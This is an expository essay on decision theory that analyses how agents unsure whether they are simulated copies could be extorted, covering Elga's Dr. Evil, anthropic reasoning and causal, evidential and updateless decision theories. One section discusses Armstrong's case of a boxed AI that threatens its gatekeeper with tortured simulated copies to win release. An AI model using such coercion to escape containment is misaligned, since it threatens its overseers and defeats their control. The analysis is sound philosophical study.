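# Threats and precommitments for agents that suspect they are being simulated

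## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires. Most work in the field assumes that the agent knows which agent it is. In a small literature, philosophers and researchers in agent foundations (the branch of AI theory that studies idealized reasoning agents) drop that assumption and study how someone could exploit an agent that is unsure whether it is real or simulated. The main contributions date from 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2016.

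Suppose an AI that manages a reserve of money gets a message from a stranger demanding payment. The stranger says he has obtained the AI's program and is running several simulated copies of it, that each copy is reading this same message now, and that any copy that refuses to pay will suffer. If the real AI pays, it loses 1,000 units of whatever it values. Each copy that refuses loses 200 units, while a copy that pays loses nothing, because its money is only part of the simulation.

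An AI that was sure of being the real one, and cared only about itself, would ignore this. The stranger can't reach it; he can only hurt programs on his own computer. But the copies have the same memories and the same message in front of them, so each has exactly the grounds for thinking itself real that the real one has. The AI therefore has to ask whether it is one of those programs. If it might be, refusing looks dangerous, and the danger has nothing to do with compassion for copies. (An AI that does care about its copies has a second and more familiar problem, which is that somebody has taken hostages.)

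### Copies, and doubt about which instance one is

An *instance* of an agent is one run of it. The *original* is the instance that acts in the world the threatener wants to influence, which here is the instance with the actual money. A *copy* is a simulated instance that cannot tell from its own experience that it is not the original. Someone might build a *hostage copy* so that they can harm it if it refuses a demand, or a *predictive copy* to find out how the original would answer.

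Wei Dai, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), describes an AI as a decision algorithm S that takes in a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. A copy is then another place where S runs on X. S can't tell from X which place it is in, since X is the same in all of them. If S is deterministic, the original and the copies all give the same answer, so the copies can't pay while the original refuses. Making such copies is difficult for the threatener, who has to reproduce the AI's memories and inputs as well as its code.

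Not knowing which instance one is differs from not knowing a fact about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) defines self-locating beliefs as beliefs about one's own position in the world, rather than about how the world is in itself. A standard example is the philosopher David Lewis's 1979 case of two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each god knows every true proposition about their world, including where both gods live and what they throw, but neither knows which god he is. Each would learn something by finding out, even though he already knows every fact about the world.

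*Self-locating uncertainty* is usually described using centered worlds. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga writes a centered world as a triple ⟨w, i, t⟩, where w is a possible world, i is an individual who exists in it, and t is a time. An agent with ordinary doubt is unsure of w, while an agent with self-locating uncertainty can be certain of w and still be unsure of i or t.

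The AI that received the stranger's message has both sorts of doubt. It may doubt the stranger's facts, including whether he really has the program, or hardware that could run it even once. Evidence can settle these questions. But if the evidence shows that everything he wrote is true, the AI knows exactly what the world contains, one original and several copies, and still doesn't know which of them it is. Checking the stranger's story may therefore leave it less sure which one it is, because if he were lying, there would be only one instance it could be.

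### What counts as a threat

A *threat* is a conditional promise of harm that someone makes in order to change the target's action, and that he would otherwise have no reason to carry out. The last condition matters most, and it holds if the threatener would not do the harm when nothing he announced or did could influence anyone's choice. The stranger presumably would not, because hurting simulated AIs uses his computing time and gains him only a chance at the payment.

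An offer differs from a threat because it contains no harm. If the stranger had offered to do some useful work for 1,000, an AI that turned him down would be where it was before. A warning does involve harm, but the harm is coming whatever the speaker gets from the listener. A data centre is warning its customers when it tells them that it will cut the power at midnight for repairs and that they will lose any unsaved work, because it would cut the power even if nobody read the notice.

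Ordinary punishment is harder to classify. A state announces in advance that it will fine burglars, partly to change what people do, which sounds like a threat. One can answer that courts have reasons besides deterrence to punish someone who has already broken the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes a long tradition, including Hobbes and Kant, that holds the state may use force to stop private violence and to make people keep their agreements. On that view, the fine enforces a standing rule, and the court would impose it even on a burglar whom no fine could deter. But if courts punish purely to deter, the test classifies punishment as a threat.

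In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann more or less accepts this. He counts criminal prosecution as a "legitimate" threat and thinks it differs from extortion mainly in practice, because the average person gains from living in a world with courts and loses from living in one with extortionists. That seems right, but it makes the distinction depend on how an institution affects most people, which one can't determine from a single demand.

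All these comparisons need a *default*, meaning what would have happened if nobody had made the demand. Stuart Armstrong, in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, uses it to state four conditions for extortion:

- The threatener's best outcome is that the target surrenders.
- Surrender is worse for the target than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the threatener than backing down, and worse than the default.
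- Carrying out the threat leaves the target worse off than the default.

The fourth condition separates extortion from hard bargaining, where a seller who walks away leaves the buyer no worse off than before they met. Armstrong's main worry is that people disagree about what the default is. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought it allowed countries to station missiles with their allies, as the United States was doing in Turkey.

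The stranger's message meets the first three conditions for extorting the original, but it meets the fourth only if the original cares what happens to the copies or can't rule out being one of them. Otherwise, if the stranger hurts every copy that refuses, the original is as well off as if he had never written.

### What makes a threat possible

Baumann's own example has no simulations in it. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each values every dollar equally. By pressing a button Alice can wipe out everything Bob owns, though doing so costs her $500, and she tells him that she will press it if he doesn't pay her $1,000. They can end up in four ways:

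| What happens | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |

All four of Armstrong's conditions hold. Baumann adds three rules of thumb for when extortion works well. The threatener should have a lot to gain compared with what she can lose (here $1,000 against $500). The target should have little to gain and a lot to lose by refusing rather than paying ($1,000 against $9,000). And carrying out the threat should hurt the target much more than the threatener (here 20 times as much).

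With the same numbers, if Bob cares only about his money on this one occasion, he should pay when he thinks the chance that Alice will press is above 10%, because refusing would then cost him more than $1,000 on average. If Alice is certain to press after a refusal, threatening is worth it for her when the chance that Bob pays is above one third. Baumann then gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his, and which he is certain to press if she presses hers. Carrying out the threat now costs Alice $2,500, the ratio of Bob's loss to hers drops from 20 to 4.4, and threatening is worth it for her only if the chance that Bob pays is above about 71%.

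These sums leave out how other people might respond. If Bob pays, they learn that he gives in to demands, so a $1,000 demand may cost him well over $1,000.

They also assume that Alice will press the button, and it isn't obvious why she would. Once Bob has refused, she can't get the $1,000, and pressing would cost her $500 for nothing. If she presses only when it benefits her, she won't press, and if Bob knows this he can ignore the threat. The stranger has the same problem, since hurting his copies after the original has refused uses electricity and gains him nothing. To be believed, a threatener needs a way to bind himself to the threat or another reason to follow through, such as protecting his reputation.

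### Precommitments and policies

*Precommitment* means binding a later choice before the situation that calls for it arises. Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, treat a commitment as a limit that a player puts on its own freedom of action, and point out that this can improve the player's position. A threat is a conditional commitment, and a threatener whose threat succeeds never has to carry it out. The target can also bind itself to refuse before anyone makes a demand.

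A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in every situation it might face, including situations that never come up. Refusing the stranger is a single act, which could follow from a policy that includes refusing everyone who backs a demand with a threat. It can be right to judge the act and the policy differently, because other people may respond to the policy before the agent acts.

### Three decision theories

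How far an agent needs to bind itself depends on how it makes decisions, and the standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already predicted the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

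*Causal decision theory* is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The agent's choice can't change what is already in the opaque box. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether that box holds $1,000,000 or nothing, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

*Evidential decision theory* is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Agents who take one box then get $990,000 on average, while those who take both get $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box.

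*Updateless decision theory*, which grew out of Wei Dai's post, is the view that an agent should follow the policy that would have looked best before it learned its present situation. According to LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, such an agent behaves as if it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box because that is the policy it would have wanted the predictor to find before the prediction was made.

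The evidential and updateless agents agree so far, but they choose differently if both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million before it chooses. In this version, the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. An evidential agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice no longer gives it evidence about whether the million is there. An updateless agent still takes only the second box, because agents with that policy are the ones who find it full.

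A causal decision theorist has some recourse in these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal decision theory can approve of cultivating a disposition to take one box, if the agent does so before the prediction, even though taking one box remains irrational once the boxes are on the table. But unlike an updateless agent, such an agent must foresee the problem and have some way to change itself in time.

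### Who might be running the simulation

A simulator can relate to the agent it simulates in one of three ways. It may communicate with the agent, as the stranger does. Elga's Dr. Evil is an agent addressed in this way, since he receives a letter about a duplicate of himself. Another is the keeper in a thought experiment of Armstrong's, whose boxed AI tells him that it is simulating him. The blog essay *The Hour I First Believed* retells this thought experiment.

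The simulator may instead be the agent's own makers. They already have its program, so they don't need to steal or guess it, and they have an ordinary reason to run it in artificial surroundings, which is to see what it does. Rolf Nelson has proposed deterring a powerful AI by using its suspicion that it is being simulated.

The simulator may instead be a party that never contacts the agent or states a demand. The same essay imagines superintelligences in other universes that work out which agents exist and simulate some of them. The agent has to infer for itself that such a simulator might exist and what it would want, so the simulator cannot influence an agent that never follows this line of thought.

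## Threats that work by making an agent doubt it is the original

Elga imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth with a bomb. The Philosophy Defense Force can't reach him, so it sends him a letter saying that it has just created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both are now reading the letter. If Dup does what amounts to surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

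Elga thinks Dr. Evil should surrender. Having read the letter, Dr. Evil can no longer tell which instance he is, like the AI that received the stranger's message. If he is Dup, refusing means torture, and his plans aren't worth that risk. Before the letter came, he might have thought such a scheme couldn't affect him, because he was sure he was Dr. Evil, he didn't care about duplicates, and a duplicate who felt equally sure would just be wrong. Elga thinks this reasoning fails once he has read the letter.

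Dr. Evil might object that he remembers being Dr. Evil. Elga answers with the case of O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car overnight. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first time. When he wakes at 1:00 he remembers no earlier awakening, but he would remember none at 2:00 either, so he can't tell from memory which time it is. Dr. Evil is in the same position. Dup also remembers growing up as an evil mastermind, so Dr. Evil can trust his memories as a record of Dr. Evil's life but can't tell from them whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup.

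### The argument for equal credence

This shows at most that Dr. Evil should have some doubt. To say how much, Elga proposes an *indifference principle*, which states that an agent should give equal credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) to being each of the instances in its world whose experience it cannot tell from its own. Dr. Evil should therefore have a credence of one half that he is Dup.

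The words "in its world" limit Elga's principle to instances that exist in the same world. There is a possible world where a brain in a vat has experiences just like yours, but Elga thinks it would be absurd to give that possibility as much credence as the ordinary one. His principle therefore gives you no reason to worry about vats unless you think such a brain actually exists.

His argument for the principle uses a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whichever way it lands. Al and the duplicate then wake up in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about what the person waking up should believe:

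1. His credence in heads should be 10%, because he knew the odds beforehand and has learned nothing about the toss.
2. On the supposition that he is Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%, because the duplication went ahead either way.
3. On the supposition that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al, *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should again be 10%.

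By claim 2, "tails and I am Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and I am Al". By claim 3, so is "tails and I am the duplicate". The two tails possibilities are equally likely, so each gets half of the 0.9 credence in tails, or 0.45. "Heads and I am Al" gets a ninth of that, or 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for "heads and I am the duplicate". His credence that he is Al is therefore 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5.

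To defend claim 3, the controversial one, Elga changes the story so that only one of the two wakes up. Al wakes if the coin lands heads, the duplicate wakes if it lands tails, and the other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes up knows that the supposition in claim 3 is true. Elga says the waker has learned nothing about the coin, since somebody was going to wake up in this state either way. If the waker could trust his memory of being Al, he should be confident that the coin landed heads. But Al could foresee the night before that whoever woke up would be confident of heads, even though the chance of tails was 90%.

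Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and each set to be tortured if it surrendered. When he read the letter, he should then think he was probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga dislikes the thought that the fate of the Earth could depend on such a "brain race", but he doesn't withdraw his conclusion.

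### The AI that threatens its gatekeeper

In 2010 Armstrong described a version of the threat made by an AI. The AI is confined to a "box", a computer where it can only calculate and talk to its human gatekeeper, and it wants him to let it out. It first says that if he refuses, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. A gatekeeper who doesn't care about copies can ignore this. The AI then adds that it will put every copy in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, reproduce his experiences since, and torture only those that refuse to release it. Finally, it asks how sure he is that he is outside the box.

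The threat here comes from an imprisoned AI. Unlike the Philosophy Defense Force, which had laboratories and staff, the AI cannot act on the outside world, and its keeper can turn it off. Its only resource is computing power, which it uses to create people it can hurt, a kind of threat that a human prisoner cannot make against his guard.

The keeper can also doubt the AI for reasons that Elga's story rules out. Nobody has vouched for the AI's honesty, and it would gain a lot by lying. He knows roughly how large the computer is, and its size limits how many people it could simulate and how fast. And if the AI knows him only through typed conversation, it is hard to see how it could have learned enough to reproduce his childhood memories.

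The threatener might make up any of the keeper's memories it doesn't know, but the copies' memories would then differ from the real keeper's, and the indifference principle would no longer apply. The keeper could still wonder whether he is one of these invented people and the real keeper is someone quite different. This is a doubt about what the world contains, so he can give it as little credence as he gives other far-fetched stories. For this reason, Elga assumes that people in Dr. Evil's world can duplicate memories but can't fabricate them from scratch.

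### When the agent should give in

Suppose that an agent has credence s that it is a copy. If it gives in, it loses c if it is the original and nothing if it is a copy. If it refuses, it loses nothing if it is the original and d if it is a copy. On average it loses (1 − s)c by giving in and sd by refusing, so it should give in when

s/(1 − s) > c/d.

The left side is the odds that the agent is a copy. For the AI with the money reserve, c is 1,000 and d is 200, so it should pay only if the odds exceed 5 (a credence above 5/6). If the AI is certain that n copies exist, its odds under the indifference principle are n to 1. With five copies it breaks even, and with six it should pay, because the expected loss is about 171 (6/7 of 200) if it refuses and about 143 (1/7 of 1,000) if it pays.

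Dr. Evil has only one duplicate, so he should surrender if torture would be worse for him than giving up his plans. Armstrong's keeper, if he believed there were three million copies of him, should release the AI unless he thinks doing so would be more than three million times as bad as the torture.

The same calculation applies to the brain race. Suppose the AI's owners have prepared m protective copies, each of which reads the stranger's message and loses 200 if it *pays*. The AI should now pay only if 200n is greater than 1,000 + 200m, or n is greater than m + 5. Each protective copy cancels one hostage copy, so the outcome depends on which side can afford more computers.

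Causal and evidential decision theorists can both accept the rule, because the copies exist whatever the agent answers, so its answer neither affects nor reveals which instance it is. An updateless agent would reject the rule, because it would also consider whether anyone would make hostage copies of an agent whose policy was to refuse.

### When the agent doubts that the copies exist

In practice the AI would rarely be certain of the stranger's claim. Suppose an outsider who has read the message assigns a probability of 0.01 to 1,000 copies existing, and 0.99 to the stranger bluffing and there being none. The indifference principle settles how the AI should divide its credence if the copies exist, but not whether the AI, which might itself be a copy, should agree with the outsider about how likely the copies are to exist. There are two well-known answers, both named by the philosopher Nick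 Bostrom.

On the *self-sampling assumption*, an agent should reason as if it had been picked at random from all the observers that actually exist in some *reference class*, the group it counts itself among. If that class is the instances reading this message, every member reads the message whether the stranger is honest or bluffing, so the AI learns nothing from it about which is true. Its credence that the copies exist stays at 0.01. If they do exist, 1,000 of the 1,001 instances are copies, so its credence that it is a copy is 0.01 × 1,000/1,001, or about 0.01.

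Under the *self-indication assumption*, an agent should also treat its own existence as evidence that there are many observers, and multiply the probability of each possibility by the number of instances in it that could be the agent. "Bluffing" gets a weight of 0.99 × 1, or 0.99, and "honest" gets 0.01 × 1,001, or 10.01, of which the copies account for 10. The total weight is 11, so the AI's credence in being a copy is 10/11, or about 0.91. In general, the odds of being a copy equal the expected number of copies.

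| What an outsider would believe | Self-sampling: credence in being a copy | Self-indication: credence in being a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 copies certainly exist | 0.86, so pay | 0.86, so pay |
| 100 copies exist with probability 0.01 | 0.01, so refuse | 0.50, so refuse |
| 1,000 copies exist with probability 0.01 | 0.01, so refuse | 0.91, so pay |
| 1,000,000 copies exist with probability 0.01 | 0.01, so refuse | 0.9999, so pay |
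| 1,000 copies exist with probability 0.9 | 0.90, so pay | 0.999, so pay |

With self-sampling and this narrow reference class, the AI can never be more confident that it is a copy than that copies exist. The stranger has to raise the AI's credence that he is telling the truth above 5/6, and claiming more copies won't help him. With self-indication, claiming more copies does help, so a claim with a probability of one in a million works if it is about more than five million copies.

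The case for self-indication is easiest to see with frequencies. Suppose 100 AIs get such a message and one of the senders is honest. The message then has 1,100 readers, 1,000 of them copies, so a reader who knows only this seems right to put its chance of being a copy at 10/11. If all the readers refuse, the copies lose a total of 200,000, and if they all pay, the 100 originals lose a total of 100,000.

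Bostrom objected to self-indication by imagining a philosopher who hears of two cosmological theories that fit the evidence equally well, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. Following self-indication, the philosopher concludes that the theory with more observers is almost certainly true and that physicists don't need to run an experiment to test it. The AI's reasoning about the stranger has the same flaw, if it is a flaw. The AI's credence in his honesty rises from 0.01 to 0.91 only because his story, if true, has more people in it.

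An AI that accepts self-indication can still resist these threats by treating claims of more copies as less believable. If it never assigns n copies a probability above 4/n, the expected number of copies never exceeds 4 and the AI never gives in. This limit is reasonable when each copy takes a fixed amount of hardware and few people own much of it. It is less reassuring if the threatener is known to run a very large data centre.

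Self-sampling doesn't always lead to refusal either. Suppose the AI puts a million other minds in its reference class, none of which has received the message. About one in a thousand members of the class is reading the message if the stranger is honest, but only one in a million is if he is bluffing. Reading it is now strong evidence that the copies exist, and the AI's credence in being one of them rises to about 0.91, as it does with self-indication. Self-sampling led to refusal before because the reference class was narrow, and philosophers don't agree on how to choose a reference class.

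### Objections to the indifference principle

All these sums assume that the original and its copies deserve equal credence. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that Elga's derivation of this is circular. In the coma case, they point out, the waker has lost the information that he is Al, and he has learned that who he is depends on how the coin landed. Let r be the credence he would have had in being Al if both had woken up. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in heads after waking in the coma case is

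0.1r / (0.1r + 0.9(1 − r)).

This comes to Elga's figure of 10% only if r is one half, which is what he set out to prove. If r is 0.9, it comes to 50%, because someone who is fairly sure he is Al should take his waking up as a sign of heads.

Elga replied to Azhar and colleagues by email that one could take claim 3 as a premise without defending it if it seems plausible on its own. They agree that this would remove the circularity, but they don't find the claim plausible on its own. The algebra is correct, and since each value of r gives a consistent set of credences, nothing in the story requires a credence of one half. Azhar and colleagues still think equal credence is a reasonable default for someone who has no reason to favour either identity, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans.

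Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, argues that Elga relies on the kind of reasoning that misleads people in the Monty Hall problem. In that problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Many people see no reason to switch to the remaining door, although switching wins two times in three. One can reply that the host's rules fix how likely he is to open each door, so the contestant can calculate what the host's choice reveals. How much Al learns by waking up, however, depends on r, which is what is in dispute.

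In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson raises a different objection, that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player has good reason to give each slot the same definite probability, but nobody has good reason to give a definite probability to war decades from now. Weatherson thinks the question of whether Al is the original is more like the question about war. He would represent Al's credence that he is the original by a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8, and use the same range for his credence that he is the duplicate. This treats the two possibilities alike without giving either a probability of one half. In the coma case, Al's credence in heads also becomes a range, because it now depends on who he is.

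Weatherson also argues that the indifference principle leads to trouble with infinities. Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a die and torture him on a six. Otherwise he will release him, make two duplicates of him as he was on entering the room, and roll again for both, doubling the group each time until a six comes up. Odysseus's chance of torture seems to be 1/6. But however many rolls it takes, more than half of all the Odysseuses are tortured, so the indifference principle seems to put his chance above 1/2. Suppose torture would lower his utility by 200 and he can avoid the risk by giving up 50. He should take the risk if his chance of torture is 1/6, but give up the 50 if it is above 1/2.

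The conflict arises only if the rolls can go on forever. With any fixed limit on the number of rolls, it's possible that nobody rolls a six and nobody suffers, so most of the group no longer suffers in every case. A threatener with a finite computer can't set up Odysseus's problem, so that problem is a weak reason to give up equal credence among seven instances.

In *Indifference*, Schwarz asks why it should matter more that two instances share a world than that they share a city. He also thinks the principle makes scepticism too easy, since anyone with the skill and money to build a brain in a vat with your experiences could make you doubt that you have hands. He prefers a rule that gives possibilities equal credence if they fit the agent's evidence and prior beliefs equally well. Before the letter came, Dr. Evil believed he was on the moon, so under this rule he should be unimpressed by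 it. But Dup, following the same rule, will also be unimpressed, and the Force will torture him.

### What is left if the principle fails

The AI can apply the give-in rule to any credence that it is a copy, even one that doesn't come from indifference. Suppose its credence that it is any particular copy is a tenth of its credence that it is the original. With n copies, the odds that it is a copy are then n/10, and the stranger needs 51 copies instead of six. If the AI's credence that it is a copy never rises above one half, however many copies there are, extra copies don't help the stranger, and he must threaten a loss greater than 1,000.

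If the AI has a range of credences, as Weatherson recommends, the rule may not settle whether to pay. A range from 0.5 to 0.95 means odds from 1 to 19, which fall on both sides of the threshold of 5. A cautious AI might compare the worst expected loss from each choice, which is 190 for refusing (at a credence of 0.95) and 500 for paying (at 0.5), and so refuse. Dr. Evil, using the same method with a range from 0 to 1, would surrender, because torture is worse for him than losing his plans. Rejecting indifference therefore makes the threat harder to mount in some cases, though it still works in others.

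### Copies that suffer whatever they answer

In a harsher variant of Armstrong's case, the AI will make copies only if the real keeper refuses, and it will torture them whatever they answer. A copy can't save itself, and the original is in no danger, so a self-interested causal decision theorist refuses.

A keeper who follows evidential decision theory may give in to the AI's threat. Suppose that the original and all the copies answer alike. If the keeper gives in, then the original gave in, the AI made no copies, and he must be the original. If he refuses, then the original refused, and he is probably one of the copies. Refusing is therefore bad news for him, even though it causes him no harm, whether he is the original or a copy.

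Whether refusing is bad enough news to make an evidential agent pay depends on the payoffs. If there are n copies and each stands to lose 200, the agent's average loss from refusing is 200n/(n + 1). This is always below 200, so the agent won't pay 1,000 to avoid it. If each copy stands to lose 2,000, two copies are enough to make it pay, since the average loss from refusing is then about 1,333. If the copies already exist and will suffer regardless of anyone's answer, paying neither reduces the harm nor gives evidence that there will be less of it, so both kinds of agent refuse.

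### Turning the AI off

The keeper may refuse and try to cut the power before the AI can torture anyone. If he is a copy, his switch is part of the simulation and can't shut down the AI. If he is the original, the AI may already have run the copies, seen them refuse and tortured them, in which case he is too late to help them.

He also can't conclude that he is the original from the fact that the torture is over. Like O'Leary, he can be unsure what time it is, and a copy that ran an hour ago had the same thoughts about being too late. Whether the AI could have finished so quickly depends on its hardware and on whether it ran the copies partly to predict his answer.

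Giving in can't undo past harm either. Cutting the power at least spares any copies that the AI hasn't run yet, and an AI that expected this response would have had little reason to make the threat.

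## Simulations run to predict how the agent will answer

A threatener gains nothing by threatening someone who is going to refuse, so he has a reason to find out how his target will respond before he makes the demand. If he has the AI's program, he can run a copy, show it the demand and see what it does. If the copy gives in, he sends the demand to the original. If the copy refuses, he looks for another victim.

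The AI that reads the stranger's message may therefore be the original, a hostage copy or a predictive copy. A hostage copy should give in, to avoid losing 200. A predictive copy should refuse, because its refusal keeps the original from getting the demand. So the AI has to consider both how likely it is to be simulated and what the simulation is for.

The argument for refusing works only if the stranger drops the demand when the copy refuses and the AI cares about the original's money even when it is a copy. An AI that cared only about the instance it is would lose nothing as a predictive copy, whatever it answered. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, consider the opposite extreme, an AI that cares only about the real world even if it is itself simulated. They think a designer might naturally build an AI that way, and they point out that Elga's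 threat of torture wouldn't influence it. The hard case is an AI between these extremes, which wants both to keep the reserve intact whichever instance it is and to avoid being hurt.

### Hostage copies against predictive copies

Suppose the stranger runs six hostage copies and one predictive copy. The AI gives equal credence to being each of the eight instances, and it assumes that the other seven will give in. Since the credences are equal, it can compare total losses instead of averages.

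| What the AI might be | Number | Total loss from giving in | Total loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A hostage copy | 6 | 0 | 1,200 |
| A predictive copy | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| All instances | 8 | 2,000 | 1,200 |

If the predictive copy gives in, the stranger sends the demand and the original, by assumption, pays 1,000. Without the predictive copy's row, giving in is better, as the give-in rule implies, because it loses 1,000 and refusing loses 1,200. Including the row raises the loss from giving in to 2,000 and leaves the loss from refusing at 1,200, so refusing is better.

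One predictive copy offsets five hostages, so the stranger now needs 11 hostage copies to make giving in the better choice again (a loss of 2,000, against 2,200 for refusing). He might also run the predictive copy only with probability q and otherwise send the demand without predicting the answer. An AI that accepts self-indication then multiplies the predictive row by q. With six hostages, the loss from giving in is 1,000 + 1,000q, so the AI should refuse if q is above 0.2.

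The stranger must also be careful about when he looks at his hostages' answers. Suppose he runs the six hostages first, hurts any that refuse, and drops the demand if he sees a refusal. Each hostage is then also a predictive copy. The agent loses 7,000 by giving in, 1,000 in each of the seven positions, but still loses 1,200 by refusing.

### When the number of copies depends on the policy

The stranger sends the demand and creates the hostages only if the predictive copy gives in. If the AI's policy is to refuse, the predictive copy is the only instance that ever reads the message, but the table shows eight instances whatever the policy is.

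Let p be the probability that any one instance gives in, with each instance deciding independently, and let n be the number of hostages the stranger makes if he goes ahead. If the AI counts harm to any hostage as its own loss, its average loss before anything happens is

p × [1,000p + 200n(1 − p)].

The first p is the chance that the predictive copy gives in, and the bracketed term is what the original and the hostages lose if it does. An AI that always gives in loses 1,000, while one that always refuses loses nothing, because the stranger never makes any hostages, however many he could make.

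An AI that decides only after reading the message may still fail to reach this policy. With 11 hostages, if the AI expects all its instances to give in, all 12 of the others exist, and refusing looks worse by 2,200 to 2,000, so it gives in. If it expects its instances to refuse, it concludes that it must be the predictive copy. Giving in would then bring about the demand and 11 hostages who refuse and suffer, a loss of 2,200, so it refuses. (If it didn't mind the other copies' suffering, it would be indifferent here, since the original would refuse and keep the money.) Each expectation confirms itself, but expecting to give in costs the AI 1,000.

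### Causal decision theory with self-locating beliefs

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies this kind of reasoning in general, starting from Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, a causal decision theorist might be in the simulation, where taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If the agent gives a credence of one half to being in the simulation, its expected gain from taking one box rather than two is $499,500 (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000), so it takes one box without giving up causal decision theory.

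In their model, a process moves through a series of states until it ends, and the agent's utility depends only on how it ends. In each state some part of the world acts, such as a copy of the agent, a predictor or another person, and its behaviour is a function of the agent's policy. One can judge a policy *ex ante*, by how well agents who have it do on average, or from the view of an agent inside the process who doesn't know which state it is in. This agent sets its credences by self-indication (which Cooper and colleagues call generalised thirding) and asks what its act would cause, assuming it follows its policy everywhere else. A policy is *ratifiable* if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it.

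Their main theorem is that a policy is ratifiable exactly when no small shift towards any action would improve the ex ante average. The best policy always passes this test, so an agent can follow it and be a causal decision theorist throughout. Other policies can pass too. With 11 hostages, always giving in is ratifiable because a 1% shift towards refusing raises the average loss from 1,000 to about 1,002. Taylor (2016), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, found the same pattern in a simpler setting, where passing this local test was necessary but not sufficient for a policy to be the best.

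Cooper and colleagues give the example of a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who must each decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, with her memory wiped in between, and counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. In one version, Theodora behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea for each decision and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Since there are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, Dorothea's credence that she is the real one is 1/7. She has three ratifiable policies: always testifying, staying silent about 88% of the time, and staying silent about 36% of the time. The 88% policy is best, and the 36% policy is the worst of all the policies available to her.

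The theorem requires that a small change in the agent's policy produce a proportionate change in what the predictor or twin does. A predictor violates this condition if it reacts very differently to an agent that is certain to refuse and one that is 99.9% likely to. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problems with such a jump, no reasonable self-locating beliefs lead a causal decision theorist to the best policy. By "reasonable" they mean, roughly, that the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of itself that exists, and none to being in a situation that never arises.

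The theorem also requires that the instances can randomise independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, after a predictor has simulated it and put $3 in the box the simulation didn't take. (If the simulation took neither, the predictor picks a box at random.) If the two instances can't differ, an agent that takes a box always loses $1, so the best policy is to take neither. But an agent that expects to take neither, and gives any credence to being the real one, will take a box, because it expects an even chance of $3 for its $1. A deterministic AI whose copies all receive the same inputs can't randomise independently, so the theorem doesn't cover it. This doesn't matter in the stranger's case, because always refusing involves no randomness and remains ratifiable.

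### When the threatener chooses whether to simulate

So far the stranger has followed a fixed rule, but a real threatener would decide whether running a simulation was worthwhile. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) models this as a game in which one player can give up some of its payoff to learn exactly what the other will do, and then makes the best reply. The other player can't tell whether it has been simulated, or can't act on that information.

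If a subsidy more than covers the cost of simulating, the simulator always simulates. Kovařík and colleagues show that the game then becomes one where the simulated player commits to an action first and the simulator responds. When a threatener simulates his target, this puts the target in the stronger position. The AI knows that the stranger will simulate it before deciding whether to threaten, and will leave it alone if it would refuse, so it refuses.

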